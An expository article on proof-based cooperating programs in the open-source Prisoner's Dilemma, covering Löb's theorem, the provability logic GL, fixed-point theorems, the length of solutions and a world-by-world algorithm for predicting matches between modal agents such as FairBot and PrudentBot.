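# Predicting what proof-based cooperating agents will do: decidability, complexity and scale

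## Agents that cooperate on the strength of a proof

Open-source game theory is the branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs and each program can read the others' source code before it acts. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without talking, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives R, and if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S, the "sucker's payoff". The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 will do (Row's payoff comes first):

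| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row and Column each gain a point by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. They each get 1 there, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

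In the source-code-swap Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D. The players still play only once, but a program's action can depend on the other program's text, so a player who submits a different program may change what the opponent does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to work by McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz between 1984 and 2004. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

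The natural program runs its opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copies the output. This works against an opponent that ignores its input. Against another program of the same kind, it never returns an answer, because each run of one program starts a new run of the other. Cooper and his co-authors break the loop with a little randomness, but a deterministic program needs some other way to predict what its opponent will do.

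Howard and McAfee each avoided the loop by comparing texts. Their program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can refer to its own source code through a standard technique called quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

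This cooperation is fragile, because two programs that differ only in a comment or a variable name will defect against each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory. Their programs would therefore not have cooperated with each other, even though both men had the same idea. A CliqueBot with a list of acceptable texts would do somewhat better, but its author would have to think of every worthwhile partner in advance.

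*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that rely on proofs instead of comparing source code. They cooperate if they can prove certain facts about what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. It can be used to reason about programs because any text can be encoded as a number, so every statement about what a program outputs, or about which proofs exist, has a counterpart in arithmetic. "PA ⊢ φ" means that PA proves the sentence φ, and □φ (read "box φ") is the arithmetical sentence that expresses "φ is provable in PA". PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA made from outside the theory, while □φ is a sentence that can itself occur in a PA proof.

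Three facts about □ hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

If a sentence has a proof in PA, then PA can prove that it does. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that a search for a proof in PA will fail, even when the sentence is 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof in PA would prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This consistency statement is written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed false sentence.

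A stronger theory can supply what is missing. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds the axiom ¬□□⊥, which means that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The same box can express provability in these theories. For example, PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ.

The central tool is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in answer to a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, about sentences that assert their own provability. Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, so one might expect PA to prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every φ. Löb showed that it does so only where it already proves φ itself:

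If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof of the theorem from the three facts above and Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets one construct self-referential sentences. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → φ).
2. From the left-to-right half and the first two facts, PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □φ).
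3. Since PA ⊢ □B → □□B, it follows that PA ⊢ □B → □φ.
4. By the supposition □φ → φ, this gives PA ⊢ □B → φ.
5. But □B → φ is equivalent to B, so PA ⊢ B, and therefore PA ⊢ □B.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give PA ⊢ φ.

Putting ⊥ for φ gives back Gödel's theorem. If PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, which is its own consistency, then it would prove ⊥.

### The logic GL

Reasoning of this sort uses very little arithmetic. What it does use has been distilled by logicians into a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb, whose formulas contain propositional letters (p, q and so on), the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are

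- all propositional tautologies,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the logic.

Its two rules let one infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A when A is a theorem. The formula □A → □□A need not be an axiom, since it follows from the other axioms.

Because of Löb's theorem, GL does not include □A → A as a general principle. Most logics of knowledge or necessity do, so intuitions from them tend to mislead here. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. This theorem justifies using GL to reason about provability in PA. No algorithm can determine for every arithmetical sentence whether PA proves it, but GL, which covers only the part of arithmetic that concerns provability, is decidable. The predictions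 below depend on this.

### Four agents

Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". The simplest agents ignore their input. CooperateBot (CB) always cooperates and DefectBot (DB) always defects, so for every opponent Y

CB(Y) ↔ ⊤ and DB(Y) ↔ ⊥.

FairBot (FB) cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:

FB(Y) ↔ □Y(FB).

In the forum post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which announced the paper of the same name, LaVictoire traces this agent to a 2010 post on LessWrong. FairBot can't be exploited as long as PA proves only true things about what programs do, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is much less clear what happens when FairBot meets FairBot, since each one's action depends on a proof about the other's. Mutual cooperation fits the definitions, and at first sight so does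 mutual defection.

Let p be the sentence FB(FB), which says that FairBot cooperates with itself. By FairBot's definition, PA proves p ↔ □p, and in particular □p → p. Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves p, so FairBot cooperates with itself.

Barasz and his co-authors, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, also give a longer proof, because the short one relies on both players being the same agent. For two separately written FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂, let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". The definitions give □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. The two programs don't need to share any code or be written in the same programming language.

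The same argument does not prove mutual defection. It would require PA to prove that if "both defect" is provable, then both agents defect. A FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The argument therefore works for cooperation but not for defection, because FairBot is defined to cooperate when it finds a proof and to defect when it finds none.

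FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, where defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. One may think this only decent. Barasz and colleagues disagree, on the ground that CooperateBot can stand for anything in the world whose behaviour does not depend on predicting yours. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated into something worse and did not, and nobody feels bound to repay it by spreading it around. PrudentBot (PB) is their improvement. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and, in addition, PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

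PB(Y) ↔ □Y(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Y(DB)).

The additional test excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot passes because its action against DefectBot is FB(DB) ↔ □⊥, so it defects if PA is consistent, which PA+1 assumes. The match between PrudentBot and FairBot then reduces to PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). This has the same circular form as a match between two FairBots, so both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because it passes its own test for a similar reason. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates.

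If PrudentBot searched for a proof in plain PA, rather than PA+1, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, it would defect against a copy of itself. The copy would fail the test because proving that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA is consistent.

The table shows the action of the agent on the left against the agent at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
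|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | C | C |

### Modal agents and their rank

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a general class, and the definition of that class is what makes prediction a well-posed problem. Call a formula fully modalized if every letter in it stands inside some □. Barasz and colleagues define an agent X to be a modal agent of rank k, for k ≥ 0, if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k and a fully modalized formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) such that, for every agent Z,

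PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

In words, X looks only at what is provable about how its opponent treats X and how it treats a fixed list of simpler agents. FairBot has rank 0, with φ(p) = □p. PrudentBot has rank 1, with DefectBot as its only reference agent and φ(p, q) = □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, their formulas containing no letters at all. (Readers who turn to Arbital's *Modal combat* should know that it also uses "rank" for the number of nested boxes, which is a different quantity.)

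Both conditions in the definition rule out unresolvable circularity. If reference agents did not have to be of lower rank, two agents could each refer to the other, and expanding their definitions would never end. Full modalization excludes an agent that does whatever its opponent does to it, X(Z) ↔ Z(X). Two such agents could both cooperate or both defect, and the definition would not determine which. If one of them played an agent that does the opposite of what its opponent does, no outcome would satisfy both definitions. The equations for a match between modal agents always have exactly one solution.

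PrudentBot provably cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, which no agent can do without consulting a third party. A rank-0 agent consults no third party, and if PA proves that such an agent X cooperates with FairBot, then X must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Let φ be X's formula. Against CooperateBot, X's action is φ(⊤). Against FairBot, it is φ(□X(FB)), since FairBot cooperates exactly when X provably cooperates with it. If PA proves X(FB), it also proves □X(FB), so it can replace □X(FB) with ⊤ in φ, and the two actions are the same.

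CliqueBot is not a modal agent. A modal agent treats any two opponents the same way if PA proves that they behave identically, but CliqueBot treats a reworded copy of itself differently from an exact copy.

### What there is to predict

An agent such as FairBot, with no limit on its proof search, may never finish running. Against DefectBot, it would search forever. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore treat their agents as having access to an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions about provability. Someone predicting the outcome of a match has no oracle, so they must calculate the outcome from the agents' formulas instead of running the match. This raises two questions: whether such a calculation exists, and how long it takes.

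Complexity theory measures how the resources a computation needs grow with the length of its input. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) observe in *Complexity Theory* that most common problems fall into a small number of classes, four of which are relevant here.

- PTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time, as a filled-in sudoku grid certifies that the puzzle has a solution.
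- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PTIME lies inside both NP and coNP, and these lie inside PSPACE. Most theorists expect these classes to differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete. Predicting a match may be easier, because a match produces only formulas of a special kind.

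"Predicting what the agents will do" can mean several things, which differ greatly in how much computation they take. The simplest case is to work out what two modal agents do to each other, given each agent's formula and its reference agents. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does this without searching for proofs, and they used it to check their examples.

In a tournament, each of N agents plays every agent, including itself. This makes N(N + 1)/2 matches, or 500,500 for 1,000 agents. Even when each match takes little computation, the total soon becomes burdensome as N grows. Agents in a large population may also have reference agents in common, so that the same sub-match recurs many times.

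A claim about every opponent, such as "FairBot is unexploitable", covers infinitely many cases, so playing matches can't prove it, although one match in which FairBot was exploited would refute it. This claim follows directly from FairBot's definition and the soundness of PA. For an agent with a long, complicated formula, there may be no such short proof, so it would be useful to have an algorithm that takes the formula and decides whether such a claim is true.

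Real programs must stop, so in a match they search only for proofs up to some length k. Finding none doesn't show that the statement is false. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, add that the search's failure, though provable, may have no proof within the same limit. The outcome can then depend on k and on details of the proof system that GL ignores. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, called the outcomes of even single games between such programs "counterintuitive and poorly understood". Two FairBots cooperate by a bounded version of Löb's theorem if k is large enough, and both defect if k is too small. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still lists how large k must be as an open problem.

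## The equation behind a match and its solution

If agents can search through proofs of any length, the outcome of a match between two modal agents follows from their formulas alone. Suppose that X and Y both have rank 0, so neither consults a third party, and call their formulas φ and ψ. Let p be the sentence "X cooperates with Y" and q the sentence "Y cooperates with X". By the definition of a modal agent, PA proves

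p ↔ φ(q) and q ↔ ψ(p).

Because PA proves that q is equivalent to ψ(p), one can write ψ(p) for q in the first equation, even inside a box. This leaves a single equation with a single unknown:

p ↔ φ(ψ(p)).

For two FairBots, φ(q) is □q and ψ(p) is □p, so the equation is p ↔ □□p. Solving such an equation means finding a formula that is equivalent to p and does not contain p. Here the solution is ⊤, so the FairBots cooperate.

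Equations for agents of higher rank have more letters. If X's formula depends on what Y does against a reference agent X₁, an extra letter stands for that action. X₁ has lower rank than X, so one can solve the match between Y and X₁ first and put its solution into the equation for the match between X and Y. The smaller match may require solving still smaller ones, but the ranks keep falling, so the process ends with agents whose formulas refer to no reference agents.

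When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, its equation is p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r), where p means that PrudentBot cooperates, q means that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and r means that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. Both q and r are ⊤, so the equation becomes p ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). Since □⊤ is true and ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, the solution is □□⊥. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if PA proves that PA is inconsistent. If everything PA proves is true, it does not prove this, so PrudentBot defects. Neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects, but PA+2 can, because its extra axiom is ¬□□⊥.

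### Existence and uniqueness

An equation such as p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and p ↔ p has more than one. Barasz and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. Strategies in that approach depended directly on the opponent's output, and in many interesting cases the resulting equations had several solutions or none.

In provability logic the problem disappears if the unknown occurs only inside boxes. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved this in the mid-1970s.

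**Fixed-point theorem.** If every occurrence of p in φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) is inside a □, then there is a formula H(q₁, …, qₙ) without p such that GL ⊢ H ↔ φ(H, q₁, …, qₙ).

H is called a fixed point of φ because putting H into φ gives back something equivalent to H. Claudio Bernardi proved that φ has essentially only one fixed point.

**Uniqueness theorem.** If H and H′ are both fixed points of such a φ, then GL ⊢ H ↔ H′.

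*A Program to Compute Gödel-Löb Fixpoints* (Fitting, 1995) gives a short proof of uniqueness inside GL. The same argument, applied to sentences of PA, is as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves H ↔ φ(H) and H′ ↔ φ(H′).
2. Since p occurs only inside boxes in φ, it makes no difference to φ which of two provably equivalent sentences takes the place of p. PA can prove this, so PA ⊢ □(H ↔ H′) → (φ(H) ↔ φ(H′)).
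3. By step 1, H can replace φ(H) and H′ can replace φ(H′). This gives PA ⊢ □(H ↔ H′) → (H ↔ H′).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ H ↔ H′.

The boxes matter in the second step. If φ(p) were just p, that step would require PA to prove "if H ↔ H′ is provable, then H ↔ H′". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves H ↔ H′, which is the conclusion of the argument.

A solution has to make the equation provable, not just true. FairBot's equation against itself is p ↔ □p. Substituting ⊥ for p gives ⊥ ↔ □⊥, which is true but equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA cannot prove it. Mutual defection is therefore not a solution.

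A solution also always exists in GL if p never occurs under a negation. Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque (2025) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on Definable Fixed Points* that this solution need not be unique. For example, p ↔ p meets the condition, but every sentence solves it, so the condition would not be enough to predict a match.

### One outcome for each match

Barasz and colleagues use the two theorems to show that, for any two modal agents X and Y, there is a letterless formula that PA proves equivalent to X(Y). This result makes prediction possible. Suppose that all the smaller matches already have letterless solutions. The equation for X(Y) then contains no letter except p, and the fixed-point theorem supplies a letterless H that satisfies it. PA also proves that X(Y) satisfies the equation, since that is how the equation arose. By uniqueness, X(Y) and H are equivalent.

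A letterless formula is either a true or a false claim about what PA proves, so the match has exactly one outcome. Because H depends only on the equation, the agents' source code affects the outcome only through their formulas.

This holds only if both players are modal agents. Barasz and his co-authors describe an agent called JustBot (JB), which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot:

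JB(Y) ↔ □Y(FB).

FairBot's definition has the same right-hand side as JustBot's, so the two take the same action against every opponent. Every modal agent also treats them alike, but a program that compares source code may not. For example, a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code will defect against JustBot, even though JustBot cooperates with it.

The definition of a modal agent allows its formula to mention only the opponent's actions. Barasz and his co-authors show that it makes no practical difference if the formula may also mention the agent's own action, or what its reference agents do to the opponent, provided that all such statements stand inside boxes. Replacing each statement about a reference agent's action with that agent's formula leaves an equation p ↔ φ(p, q, …), in which p is the agent's own action and the other letters are actions of the opponent.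 The fixed point of φ does not contain p, and letters that stood only inside boxes in φ still do so in the fixed point. The fixed point is therefore a formula that the original definition allows.

### Sambin's construction

Proofs of the fixed-point theorem generally come with a method for finding H. Sambin's is among the simplest. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* presents it under the name "k-decomposition". To solve p ↔ φ(p):

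1. Write φ(p) as B(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)), where B contains no p of its own. (This is always possible if every p stands inside a box.) If k is 0, then p does not occur in φ at all, and φ is the solution.
2. For each i from 1 to k, replace □Dᵢ(p) in φ with ⊤. The new equation has only k − 1 boxes to deal with. Solve it by the same method and call the solution Hᵢ.
3. The solution of the original equation is H = B(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

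Löb's theorem lets us replace □Dᵢ(p) with ⊤, even though nobody has shown that □Dᵢ(p) is true. Let p be a sentence that satisfies the original equation. If □Dᵢ(p) holds, then p also satisfies the shortened equation, so p and Hᵢ are provably equivalent, and □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) holds as well.

For the other direction, suppose that PA proves Dᵢ(Hᵢ). PA then proves that if Dᵢ(p) is provable, p is equivalent to Hᵢ, and therefore Dᵢ(p) is true. This gives □Dᵢ(p) → Dᵢ(p), so PA proves Dᵢ(p) by Löb's theorem. Hence □Dᵢ(p) and □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) are equivalent, and □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) can replace □Dᵢ(p) in B.

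The equation p ↔ ¬□p has one box, with B(d) = ¬d and D₁(p) = p. Replacing the box with ⊤ gives p ↔ ¬⊤, whose solution H₁ is ⊥. The solution of the original equation is therefore ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence is constructed to be equivalent to its own unprovability, so it satisfies this equation and is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. The same equation describes self-play by an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The agent cooperates with itself because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that it does.

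With two boxes the method has to call on itself. Consider

p ↔ (□p → □¬p).

- Replacing □p with ⊤ leaves p ↔ □¬p. This has one box, and replacing that box with ⊤ gives ⊤. Its solution is therefore □¬⊤, or □⊥, so H₁ is □⊥.
- Replacing □¬p with ⊤ leaves p ↔ (□p → ⊤), which is simply p ↔ ⊤. So H₂ is ⊤.
- Putting H₁ into the first box and H₂ into the second gives □□⊥ → □¬⊤, which simplifies to □□⊥ → □⊥.

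The theorem also applies to several equations at once. Arbital proves that n equations in n unknowns have a joint solution if all the unknowns are inside boxes. The proof is to solve the first equation for p₁ in terms of the other unknowns, substitute the result into the second, solve that for p₂, and so on. The pair of equations for a match is the case n = 2.

### The same FairBot in different words

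Several people have proposed agents that seem to express fairness differently from FairBot. In each proposal below, p is the agent's own action and q is its opponent's action towards it.

The LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice* describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it returns the same value as its opponent. Leaving aside the program's enormous limit on proof length, the condition is p ↔ □(p ↔ q). A closely related agent cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, then so does my opponent", which is p ↔ □(p → q). Another version comes from James Payor. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate given a proof that the agent itself cooperates:

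p ↔ □(□p → q).

All of these conditions have a single outer box, so Sambin's method takes one step. Replacing the box with ⊤ gives H₁ = ⊤, and putting ⊤ for p inside the box gives

- □(⊤ ↔ q), which is □q,
- □(⊤ → q), which is □q,
- □(□⊤ → q), which is again □q.

But p ↔ □q is the definition of FairBot. One can check the second case directly by substituting □q for p in p ↔ □(p → q), which gives □q ↔ □(□q → q). The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom, and the left-to-right direction is trivial.

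The calculation also explains why people keep arriving at the same agent. Take any condition of the form p ↔ □F(p, q). Its solution is □F(⊤, q), so it defines FairBot whenever F(⊤, q) is equivalent to q. In other words, F only has to say that the opponent cooperates in the case where the agent does. What F says about the other case has no effect on the agent's behaviour. (FairBot is still not the only unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself.)

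This went unnoticed for a while in the case of Payor's version. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* treated it as a new kind of FairBot, one that reasons about a hypothetical in which it has already cooperated. In the discussion below the post, its author found that proving the agent defects against DefectBot requires assuming consistency. The same holds for the original FairBot, since both definitions reduce to p ↔ □⊥ in that match. A follow-up in July 2026 was titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

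The post's case for Payor's version rested both on its behaviour and on the argument that its proof of mutual cooperation is simpler, since it does not need the auxiliary self-referential sentence used in the proof of Löb's theorem. Equivalent definitions can lead to proofs of different lengths, so the equivalence in GL does not settle which version would do better with a limited proof search.

### How long the solution can be

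Sambin's method always works, but the formula it produces may be far longer than the equation. Suppose that φ has k outer boxes with one p in each. The solution contains k solutions of equations with k − 1 boxes, each of which contains k − 1 solutions of equations with k − 2 boxes, and so on. This makes k × (k − 1) × … × 1 pieces, or 3,628,800 for ten boxes. If n is the length of φ, counting every letter, connective and box, Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque obtain an upper bound of 2^O(n log n) for the length of the solution, where the exponent is at most some constant times n log n.

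Many of the pieces are identical, because replacing the first box and then the second with ⊤ gives the same result as replacing them in the opposite order. There are therefore at most 2ᵏ different equations to solve, or 1,024 for ten boxes. Storing each solution once and referring back to it saves a great deal of space, but the number of equations still doubles with each additional box.

The other known proofs also produce solutions at least exponentially longer than φ. Until recently, nobody knew whether a better method could avoid this. Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque showed that no method can, by finding a sequence of short equations that have only long solutions.

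Their argument uses trees of "worlds", drawn with the root at the top. To evaluate a GL formula on such a tree, one first decides which letters are true at which worlds. □A then holds at a world if A holds at every world below it, and ◇A, short for ¬□¬A, holds there if A holds at some world below it.

The equations describe a binary tree. In a notation slightly simpler than the original, let Lᵢ and Rᵢ label the left and right nodes at height i, and let l and r record whether a node's parent was a left or a right node. The nth equation says that x is equivalent to the conjunction, for all i from 0 to n, of

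- Lᵢ₊₁ → ◇(Lᵢ ∧ l ∧ x ∧ ¬Lᵢ₊₁) ∧ ◇(Rᵢ ∧ l ∧ x ∧ ¬Lᵢ₊₁),
- Rᵢ₊₁ → ◇(Lᵢ ∧ r ∧ x ∧ ¬Rᵢ₊₁) ∧ ◇(Rᵢ ∧ r ∧ x ∧ ¬Rᵢ₊₁).

At a world with the label Lₙ₊₁, x therefore requires a left node and a right node at height n, and x must hold at both. Each of these nodes then requires two more below it, down to height 0. The equation needs at most 41n symbols because x refers back to itself at every level. Without x, the obvious way to describe the tree is to write out the left and right halves separately at every level, which doubles the length with each level.

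To prove that no cleverer description exists, Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque use a game between Hercules and the Hydra. The Hydra begins by putting some trees on the left, where the formula in question is true at the root, and some on the right, where it is false. Hercules has to separate the two sides, and each of his moves corresponds to one symbol of a formula:

- With ∨ he divides the trees on the left between two new positions, and with ∧ he divides those on the right. He must then win both positions.
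- With ◇ he chooses one world below the root of each tree on the left and continues from there. Each tree on the right gives way to all the trees that start at worlds below its root. With □ the two sides swap roles.
- He can close a position if some letter, or the negation of one, is true at every root on the left and false at every root on the right.

Hercules can be sure of winning within N moves exactly when the formula has an equivalent of length N or less, so a lower limit on the moves he needs also applies to the length of every equivalent formula. He can never win a position in which the same tree appears on both sides.

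For the nth equation, the Hydra uses 2ⁿ pairs of trees. The trees in a pair are so similar that Hercules can tell them apart only by following one branch to its end. That branch turns left or right at each level, in a different pattern for each pair. The other branches contain copies of other trees in the collection, and if Hercules follows one, he ends up with the same tree on both sides. Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque prove that no closing move works for two pairs, so Hercules needs at least 2ⁿ closing moves and every solution of the nth equation has at least 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 20, the equation has at most 820 symbols, and its shortest solution has at least 1,048,576.

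This holds even in a language with a single symbol for A ∧ □A, which might have shortened the formulas. A small gap remains between the lower bound of 2^Ω(n), whose exponent grows at least in proportion to n, and the upper bound of 2^O(n log n). The lower bound applies only to formulas written out in full. Whether a solution must have exponentially many *different* subformulas is an open question, which matters for computation because a program can store repeated parts once.

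The letters left in the equation matter for prediction because they can affect how long the solution must be. The nth equation of Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque has more than 2n letters besides x, and the solution must be correct whatever they stand for. Some of these letters occur outside all boxes, so the equations do not themselves define modal agents, but they do rule out any general method that always gives short solutions. In a fully specified match, letterless formulas replace every letter except the unknown, and the solution does not grow exponentially in this way.

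### Other methods and programs

Gleit and Goldfarb (1990), in *Characters and fixed points in provability logic*, prove the theorem using "characters", formulas that describe what is true at a world and at the worlds below it, down to a given depth. Lisa Reidhaar-Olson published another proof at about the same time. Chvalovský (2007), in *Explicitní pevné body v logice dokazatelnosti*, a thesis in Czech, works through one construction based on worlds and two that manipulate formulas directly. The thesis gives upper bounds on the length of the solutions and on how deeply their boxes are nested, and treats equations with a single outer box and equations without other letters as special cases.

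Fitting used a different method and implemented it in Prolog. The method relies on Craig's interpolation theorem, which holds for GL. If A → C is a theorem, then there is a formula B, containing only letters that A and C share, such that A → B and B → C are theorems. Because solutions are unique, if p and p′ both solve the same equation, then p implies p′. This statement can be written as an implication in which p occurs only on the left and p′ only on the right. The formula B for this implication then contains neither p nor p′, and it is the solution.

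To find B, the program assumes that the implication fails and breaks it into smaller parts until every branch of the search contains a contradiction. It then works backwards, assembling B from the branches. It joins the two results of a split with "or" if the formula that caused the split came from the left of the arrow, and with "and" if it came from the right. Earlier writers had dismissed this method as too unwieldy to be practical, but Fitting found it reasonably efficient as long as the formulas were not too complicated. It still cannot avoid the exponential lower bound, which Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque extend to interpolants by showing that some pairs of short formulas have only exponentially long interpolants between them.

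Sevilla's *Modal logic in the Wolfram Language* offers software aimed more directly at modal agents. The software can compute the outcomes of matches, but it is very inefficient and suits only a small number of them.

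## Evaluating a match world by world

Sambin's method predicts a match by rewriting formulas. One can also predict it without rewriting them, by working out what each agent does in a series of imaginary situations, or "worlds", until its behaviour stops changing. This takes only polynomial time, and the results give the solution of the equation.

### Kripke frames for GL

A Kripke frame is a set of worlds with a relation that determines which worlds "see" which others. The trees of worlds in the last section are Kripke frames, and formulas work the same way on any frame. □A holds at a world if A holds at every world it sees, so every boxed formula, even □⊥, holds at a world that sees nothing.

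Brogi (2023) lists three conditions that the frames for GL satisfy: there are finitely many worlds, no world sees itself, and if u sees v and v sees w, then u sees w. GL proves a formula exactly when the formula holds at every world of every such frame, no matter which letters are true at which worlds.

These conditions match how provability behaves. The third makes □A → □□A hold at every world. Because no world sees itself, □A can hold at a world where A is false, so □A → A is not a law.

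Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, holds at every world. Suppose □A fails at a world w. Then w sees a world where A is false. If that world sees another one where A is false, we move to it and repeat. The frame is finite and has no loops, so the walk must end at a world v where A is false but A holds at every world v sees. At v, □A is true and A is false, so □A → A fails. Since the frame is transitive, w sees v, so □(□A → A) fails at w.

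### Why a single chain is enough

These frames can branch in complicated ways, but the branching makes no difference for letterless formulas. The height of a world is the number of steps in the longest path starting there, where each step goes from a world to one it sees. For example, a world of height 3 sees worlds of heights 0, 1 and 2, and no others.

Whether a letterless formula holds at a world depends only on the world's height. This is clear for ⊤ and ⊥, and the connectives preserve it. The operator □ also preserves it, because two worlds of the same height see worlds of exactly the same heights. Testing a letterless formula therefore requires only one world of each height. These worlds form a chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each world sees all the lower-numbered ones.

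This argument fails for formulas with letters, because a letter p may be true at one world of height 2 and false at another. Deciding whether GL proves such a formula is correspondingly harder (PSPACE-complete).

Each world on the chain has a meaning in arithmetic. At world 0, □⊥ holds, so PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ fails but □□⊥ holds, so PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world n, the first inconsistent theory in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2, … is PA+n. In reality all these theories are consistent, so no world on the chain describes the real situation. But every letterless formula has its real truth value at all worlds from some point on.

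### The algorithm

The match equations contain a letter for each action, and every such letter stands inside a box in the agents' formulas. At any world, the boxed formulas therefore determine the actions, and what happens at lower worlds determines the boxed formulas. This gives a procedure:

1. List every boxed formula in the equations, including those inside other boxes. At world 0, mark them all true.
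2. Use the marks to compute every agent's action at the current world. Then compute whether the formula inside each box holds there.
3. Move to the next world. Keep a box marked true only if it was true at the last world and the formula inside it held there too.
4. If no mark has changed, stop. The actions just computed are the real outcome. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The third step works because world n + 1 sees the same worlds as world n, and also world n itself.

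The equation for PrudentBot's match against CooperateBot was p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r). Here q and r are CooperateBot's actions against PrudentBot and DefectBot, and both are true at every world.

| World | □q | □⊥ | □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | false | true | C | C |
| 2 | true | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | true | false | false | D | C |

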